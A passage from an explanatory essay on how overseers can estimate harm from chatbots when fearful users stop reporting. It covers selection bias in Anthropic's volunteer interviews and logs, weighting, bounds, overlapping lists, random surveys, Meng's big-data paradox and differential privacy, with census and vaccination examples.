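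These people chose to take part, so their large number does not make them representative. If, for illustration, 20 million people had received the invitation, the participation rate would have been 0.4%. By Bethlehem's formula, the maximum bias would then be almost 16 standard deviations, nearly twice the maximum for the Dutch web survey. The actual bias is probably far smaller, but the number of interviews is not evidence of this.

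The method leaves out people who have never used Claude and most of those who stopped using it, including anyone who left because it had harmed them. It also leaves out business and API users (Anthropic). Invited users who distrust Anthropic would have had to describe their worries to its own chatbot. In later interviews, the company may combine a person's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and may share interview data with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the person's choices (Anthropic). These uses make the answers more valuable to researchers but could discourage wary people from taking part.

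A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a country's home addresses, so it can reach people who use other chatbots, have stopped using chatbots or never started. It still misses people who aren't on the list, such as those without a fixed address, and people who refuse to answer, probably including some immigrants who fear the government.

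Probability samples are also expensive, so they are usually too small to study rare harms. If one adult in 1,000 had suffered serious harm from a chatbot, a sample of 2,000 would include about two such people. A group of 80,000 volunteers would include about 80 if harmed people were as likely to join as anyone else. An overseer could learn much more about how the harm happens from 80 accounts than from two, but would need the probability sample to estimate how common it is.

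The wording of questions about trust also matters. In another survey, Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This figure does not measure whether people trust AI companies with their data. Someone may want the government to regulate AI companies and still believe that those companies keep conversations confidential.

### Whether conversation data avoid selection bias

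For personal accounts on a single chatbot, conversation logs largely avoid the problem of relying on volunteers, because they include almost everyone who uses the product. This is an advantage over complaints and public posts. Even after some users delete conversations, the logs will include many people who would never fill in a form.

Overseers cannot count on that coverage, because they see only what the company chooses to analyse and share. Anthropic chose the three outside groups partly because it already knew and trusted them, and its staff made the final decision about which results to release. Independent researchers whose questions could embarrass the company may have to settle for WildChat.

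The logs also depend on what users are willing to write. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10,000 of whom would normally mention suicidal thoughts. After a news story about chatbots and the police, 3,000 of them decide not to. The logs still cover all million users, but the share who appear to have suicidal thoughts falls from 1% to 0.7%. The omission doesn't show in the logs, just as a relative left off a census form doesn't show in the census.

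Unlike refusing to answer a survey, this silence changes what happens to the user as well as what the company knows. The 3,000 people cannot receive a harmful reply to something they never wrote, but they also lose any help the chatbot might have given. The logs would still accurately record the conversations that took place. But if those users took their questions to another chatbot, they could be harmed there, and the first company would see only an improvement.

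Holding back a single detail can also cause harm that doesn't appear in the logs. Someone who is afraid to mention that they take an illegal drug might ask whether a common painkiller is safe and get an answer that is correct for most people. If the combination makes them ill, the conversation will still look like good advice, whether it is analyzed with Clio or read by an employee.

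## Estimating harm when some people have stopped reporting

When an overseer suspects that people have stopped reporting harm, statisticians can still estimate how much has occurred. They can reweight the answers they have, calculate how large the harm could be, compare two lists of victims, or ask a random sample of people whether they reported. Each method relies on an assumption about the people who did not report, and fear can make that assumption false.

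### Weighting with linked records

Weighting works if the people who answer resemble the people in their own group who don't. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, only 20% of the 100,000 wary users answered after the loss of trust, compared with 60% of the others, and the estimated harm rate fell from 1.40% to 1.14%. An overseer who knew which users were wary could correct this by dividing the number of harmed respondents in each group by that group's response rate. The 20,000 wary respondents included 1,000 who had suffered the harm, which gives an estimate of 5,000 among all wary users. The 540,000 other respondents included 5,400, which gives 9,000. The total is 14,000, or the correct rate of 1.40%.

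The correction works because harmed and unharmed users within each group were equally likely to answer. If wary users who had suffered the harm answered at a rate of only 10%, half the rate of other wary users, the raw estimate would be 1.05%. Weighting would raise it only to 1.16%, which removes less than a third of the error. In practice the overseer would probably do even worse, because no official list shows who is wary, and age and sex are poor substitutes.

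The U.S. Census Bureau checks whether its survey weights correct for nonresponse by using records that exist for households whether or not they respond. Each spring it adds income questions to the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly labour survey. The Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024) describes how staff linked the sampled addresses to earlier census and survey answers and to the earnings that employers report to the tax authority, so that they could compare households that had responded with those that had not.

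From 2020 onwards, respondents earned noticeably more than nonrespondents, and the gap was generally wider than before the pandemic. The bureau calculated new weights that gave low-income households more influence. The weights lowered its income estimates by 2% to 3% in every survey from 2020 to 2024, and raised the poverty rate by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. For 2017 to 2019, they made no significant difference to median income or poverty.

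The ordinary weights had been good enough, but they stopped working, so anyone comparing the 2019 and 2020 surveys would have overestimated income growth by 2 to 3 percentage points. In September 2026 the bureau said that nonresponse was still biasing these statistics. *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) put median household income for 2025 at $87,460. If the bias is still 2% to 3%, the better weights would give a figure between about $84,800 and $85,700.

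The same missing households affect the unemployment rate much less. *Incorporating Administrative Data in Survey Weights* (Eggleston, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reweighted the monthly survey with administrative records and found that any bias in the unemployment rate was about the size of its normal margin of error.

Records also have gaps. *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data*, a Census Bureau working paper, warns that linked data can have selection bias because staff cannot match some people to an identifier. People who avoid the government are probably harder to match, as they were in the 2019 citizenship test.

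A chatbot company's logs are similar to administrative records because they show how often each user talks to the chatbot and about what. The company could use them to check whether people who ignore its surveys have more sensitive conversations than people who answer. But it would have to analyze the conversations of people who may have refused the survey to protect their privacy.

### Bounds on the missing answers

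An overseer who has no such records can calculate the lowest and highest harm rates that fit the answers received. In the chatbot example, 560,000 people took part and 6,400 of them reported harm, while 440,000 stayed silent. The true rate is between 0.64% (6,400 in a million), if none of the silent users suffered the harm, and 44.64% (446,400 in a million), if all of them did. This range assumes only that the participants told the truth, but it is far too wide to guide a decision.

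Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The range here spans a factor of about 70, so it would narrowly qualify for an estimate.

A modest assumption greatly narrows the range of possible rates. If the overseer assumes that silent users suffer the harm at between one and five times the participants' rate of 1.14%, the overall rate must lie between 1.14% and 3.15%. The upper figure assumes that 5.7% of silent users, or about 25,100 people, suffer the harm in addition to the 6,400 who reported it. The true rate of 1.40% lies inside this range because silent users in the example suffer the harm at about one and a half times the participants' rate.

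Bounds also help the overseer avoid announcing a false improvement. Before the loss of trust, 600,000 people took part and 8,400 reported harm, so the same assumption would have given a range of 1.40% to 3.64%. The simple estimates fell by almost a fifth, but the two ranges overlap too much to support a claim that harm had fallen.

The narrower range is reliable only if the assumption behind it is correct. If angry users are the most eager to respond, the silent ones suffer less harm than the participants, and the true rate could be below 1.14%. An overseer might base the multiple on a study of people who answered only after many reminders, but people who never answer may differ from them too.

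Mira and Bollinger (2022), in *Credible Interval Estimates of the Size and Legal Composition*, applied the assumption-free method to the number of foreign-born people in the United States. They used the American Community Survey, in which the share of people with no answer to the citizenship question rose from 2.06% in 2009 to 7.42% in 2019. The Census Bureau fills in the missing answers by assuming that people who skip the question would answer it as similar people do. Mira and Bollinger instead set every missing answer to one extreme and then to the other, except where the parents' answers settled a child's status.

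| Group, 2019 | Usual estimate | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 44.9 million | 40.4 million | 59.4 million |
| Noncitizens | 21.7 million | 19.7 million | 38.7 million |
| Undocumented immigrants | about 11 million | 7.3 million | 23.3 million |

The range in the last row is especially wide because researchers have to infer who is undocumented from several questions, each with its own missing answers. Mira and Bollinger could not tell from these ranges whether the undocumented population had grown or shrunk since 2009.

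The highest figures are very unlikely, since they assume almost everyone who skipped the question was an immigrant. But the usual estimates may well be somewhat low. Mira and Bollinger cite research using linked records in which noncitizens were significantly more likely than citizens to skip the question. They also found that people who responded only by telephone or in person were about six percentage points more likely to be foreign-born than people who responded online or by mail.

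Even these ranges understate the uncertainty, because they account for skipped questions but not for households that never responded. In the CPS, only about 1% of respondents skip the citizenship question, but far more households refuse the whole survey. Assumption-free bounds on its count of immigrants would therefore be much too wide to settle the dispute over how many left in 2025.

### Overlapping lists

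If two organisations separately collect reports of the same harm, researchers can use the overlap between their lists to roughly estimate how many affected people neither has heard from. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose that a chatbot harms 1,000 people, 500 of whom would never report it to anyone. Of the other 500, a regulator hears from 200 and a charity hears from 150, and 60 people report to both. The charity has therefore heard from 60 of the regulator's 200 people, or 30%. If it hears from 30% of everyone, its 150 reports imply a total of 500. The standard estimate does this in one step:

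200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two organisations know of only 290 different people, so the method correctly estimates that another 210 were willing to report but had not done so. It misses all of the other 500, because they had no chance of appearing on either list and so could not affect the overlap.

The method can therefore make a loss of trust look like a fall in harm. If only 200 of the 1,000 people had been unwilling to report a year earlier, the same calculation would have given 800. The estimate would then drop from 800 to 500 with no change in the harm, and it would look more trustworthy than a raw count because it had been corrected for underreporting.

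The lists must also be independent, meaning that people on one are no more or less likely than others to be on the second. If confident people tend to report to both, the overlap might be 100 and the estimate only 300. If people who have told the charity feel they have done enough, the overlap might be 30 and the estimate 1,000, which is correct only by accident. Public databases of AI incidents would be a poor choice of lists, because most draw on the news and a case that makes headlines is likely to appear in all of them.

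A list that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report would solve the larger problem. Suppose hospital records identified 100 of the 1,000 victims, including people who would never complain. The regulator's 200 reports cover a fifth of all victims, so they should include about 20 of the hospital's patients. The estimated total is then 200 × 100 / 20, or 1,000, which is correct. But a hospital would usually learn about the chatbot only if the patient mentioned it.

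Someone also has to recognise the same person on both lists, which requires names or other identifying details. NASA, for example, removes pilots' identities from the reports they send it, so nobody could match those reports to another list by name. Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it can make it impossible to estimate how many others have not reported.

### A small survey alongside the reports

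Another approach is to ask a random sample of people whether they suffered the harm and, if so, whether they reported it. The National Crime Victimization Survey does this for crime. The answers give the reporting rate, and dividing the number of reports by this rate gives the total harm.

In the chatbot example, suppose an independent body randomly selects 10,000 of the million users and all of them answer honestly. About 140 will have suffered the harm, and about 64 of those will have reported it, a reporting rate of 45.7%. Dividing the 6,400 reports by this rate gives 14,000, the true total. With only 140 victims in the sample, chance alone could put the estimate between roughly 11,900 and 17,100.

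The overseer could estimate the total about as precisely from the survey alone, since 140 victims among 10,000 people is 1.4%. The reporting rate has other uses. If the overseer repeats the survey every year, a fall in the rate shows that people have become less willing to report. The overseer can also use the latest rate to correct the counts of reports received between surveys, as long as the rate has not changed since.

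A random survey underestimates harm if people who were afraid to report are also afraid to answer it. If victims who had not reported were half as likely to take part as those who had, the survey would find 64 who had reported and only 38 who had not. The reporting rate would appear to be 63%, and the estimated total would be about 10,200. This is better than 6,400 but still more than a quarter too low.

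People can also take part and deny the harm. Meyer, Mittag and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error*, linked the bureau's income survey to administrative records covering more than two decades. For nearly half of the 18 kinds of income and government benefit they examined, the survey's bias exceeded 40%. The main cause was respondents failing to mention money or benefits they had received, rather than nonresponse. Forgetting may explain much of this, but an overseer asking about suicidal conversations should expect at least some people to say no when the answer is yes, and raising the response rate would not fix that.

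### Why more responses do not help

A chatbot company could easily collect far more answers than an independent survey, by showing every user a pop-up question. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why this may make the estimate no better. If *n* people out of a population of *N* answer, then the error in their average is exactly

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × *σ*

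Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity measured, and *ρ* is the correlation between that quantity and whether a person answered. The identity closely resembles Bethlehem's formula for bias, but it depends on who actually answered rather than on each person's chance of answering, so it gives the error in one particular set of answers.

In a random sample, *ρ* is tiny because chance decides who is included. It can be much larger when people choose whether to respond. The middle term depends on the share of the population that responds, not the number of responses. If 250,000 of 255 million adults respond, this term is about 32, so even a very weak correlation produces a large error.

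COVID-19 vaccination allowed a rare test of survey accuracy, because the US government knew roughly how many adults had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates from three surveys with the official count.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
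|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook users' news feeds | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | Emails and texts to randomly selected households | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | An online panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

By the identity, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the Facebook survey is enough to produce a 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the survey's 250,000 weekly responses were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The survey's margin of error was still tiny, because the usual calculation allows for chance but not for bias.

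Weighting did not correct the errors in the larger surveys. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. How the surveys recruited people therefore seems to have mattered more than how they weighted the answers. Ipsos, for example, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither.

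The large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so an overseer could not have relied on their trends either. The correlation between being vaccinated and answering a survey can strengthen even if nobody becomes more or less willing to answer. Early in 2021, many people were unvaccinated because they were not yet eligible. Later, vaccination depended more on people's own choices, which may have been more closely related to their willingness to answer.

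Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. But *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) also reports that a survey in India with about 25,000 responses was less accurate than one with 2,700. Meng calculated that a sample of about 2.3 million American voters in 2016 would have estimated support for Donald Trump no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

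In the chatbot example, more than half of all users answered, so the middle term of the identity is only 0.89. Even so, their 560,000 answers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 2,100 randomly chosen users who all respond. An overseer would probably learn more by paying to persuade a few thousand randomly chosen people to answer than by paying to collect another 100,000 voluntary responses.

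### Differential privacy and willingness to share

All these methods would work better if fewer people were afraid to answer. Differential privacy reduces one risk they face, that someone could work out an individual's answer from published statistics. It adds random noise to the statistics, and a number called epsilon (*ε*) sets how much. Including one person's data can raise or lower the chance of publishing any particular result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, which is about 1.65 when *ε* is 0.5. A smaller *ε* means more noise and stronger protection.

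The overseer would typically add or subtract about three when publishing the number of harmed users with *ε* set at 0.5. This makes no practical difference to a total of 6,400. But if only two people in a small town had reported the harm, the published figure could easily be zero or five, so a neighbour could not safely infer anything from it.

The June 2026 order against adding noise to Census Bureau statistics ruled out this method at the bureau. APDU, an association of data users, opposes the order. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026) argues that noise can give more accurate figures than rounding, and says that the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey's one-year results.

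Adding noise to published totals doesn't protect people if the collector misuses their original answers or has to hand them to the police. A stricter version, local differential privacy, adds the noise before an answer leaves the user's device. For example, software could send each person's true yes-or-no answer three quarters of the time and the opposite answer the rest of the time. Nobody who obtained a "yes" could be sure it was true, but the collector could still estimate the overall rate because it would know how often answers were reversed.

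This protection makes rare harms harder to estimate. With 560,000 participants, the noise would add a margin of error of about 0.23 percentage points to the estimate of 1.14%. In a survey of 10,000 people, the margin would be about 1.7 points, which is larger than the true rate. The noise is therefore most damaging to small random surveys, which are the best at avoiding selection bias.

Experiments suggest that explaining differential privacy can make people more willing to share data, but the wording matters. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *"I need a better description"*, surveyed 2,424 people. Respondents were more willing to share information when they thought it was less likely to leak in the ways that differential privacy prevents. But the descriptions of differential privacy that organisations used gave people haphazard and sometimes misleading ideas of what it protected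 them from.

Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication*, tested descriptions of differential privacy for a health app. People understood the method better when the description explained its consequences instead of how it works. With those descriptions, they were also more willing to share data under the local version, which protects them from the company as well as from outsiders.

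In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023) told some of their 963 respondents how strong the privacy protection was, for instance by giving the odds that someone could infer their answer. These respondents were more willing to share data than those who read a standard explanation without this information. Their willingness fell as the protection weakened, so they seem to have responded to the guarantee itself and not just to reassuring language.

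These results are more encouraging than those of the census experiments, in which varying the assurance of confidentiality made little difference. But Nanayakkara and colleagues asked people about an imagined request, and the 2000 census showed how far such answers can differ from behaviour. Their respondents had also agreed to take part in a study, so the most distrustful people were probably missing.
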